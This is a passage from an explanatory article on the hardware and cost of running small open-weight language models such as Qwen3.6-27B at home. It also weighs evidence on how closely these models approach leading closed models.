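People can also run smaller models. In his guide *local llm*, the programmer James O'Beirne recommends two RTX 3090s, at about $2,000, for running Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its weights take up 13.5 GB at 4 bits, so two cards leave plenty of room for context. O'Beirne warns against letting a model spill into ordinary memory, which he says usually makes it too slow for agents. TWiT's *Affordable AI* (2026) describes a cheaper setup, in which the technology reviewer Lon Seidman runs models of about this size on a secondhand V100, an old data-center GPU with 32 GB. The card costs around $700, plus the computer and an enclosure.

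How useful this is depends on how far small models trail the best ones. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by about three months on average, and that the best models for a single consumer GPU lagged by six to twelve months. These estimates predate GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6, but evidence from 2026 also suggests that the largest open models are much closer to the leaders than small ones. DeepLearning.AI reported that GLM-5.2 rivaled the leading closed models on agentic tasks, and Unsloth put MiniMax-M3 on par with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither comparison shows that a heavily compressed copy run at home would do as well, and closed models have improved since.

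Kinsley's reported comparison with Claude Code has the same limitation, since the viewer didn't say which compressed version Kinsley ran or what tasks he tried. Claude Code also gives its model tools for reading files, editing them and running commands, so a fair test would give both models the same tools. Another member of the forum expected most organizations to use open models for routine coding and closed ones for the hardest problems, which fits the evidence better than a general claim that the two are equal.

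The evidence for small models is mostly about how much they have improved. In a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026), a developer conference, Osman points out that an RTX 3090 that once ran Llama 2 can now run a 27B Qwen model. He says these models surpass Meta's Llama 3 405B, from roughly a year and a half earlier, though he doesn't specify a test. At 4 bits, the 405B model needs about 203 GB for its weights, fifteen times as much as Qwen. If Osman is right, the hardware needed for that level of ability went from a multi-GPU server to a single used card.

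Kinsley's Puget workstation has the same two cards that O'Beirne recommends, so it should run Qwen3.6-27B comfortably. The machine on which he reportedly ran GLM-5.2 cost about fifty times as much as those cards do now.
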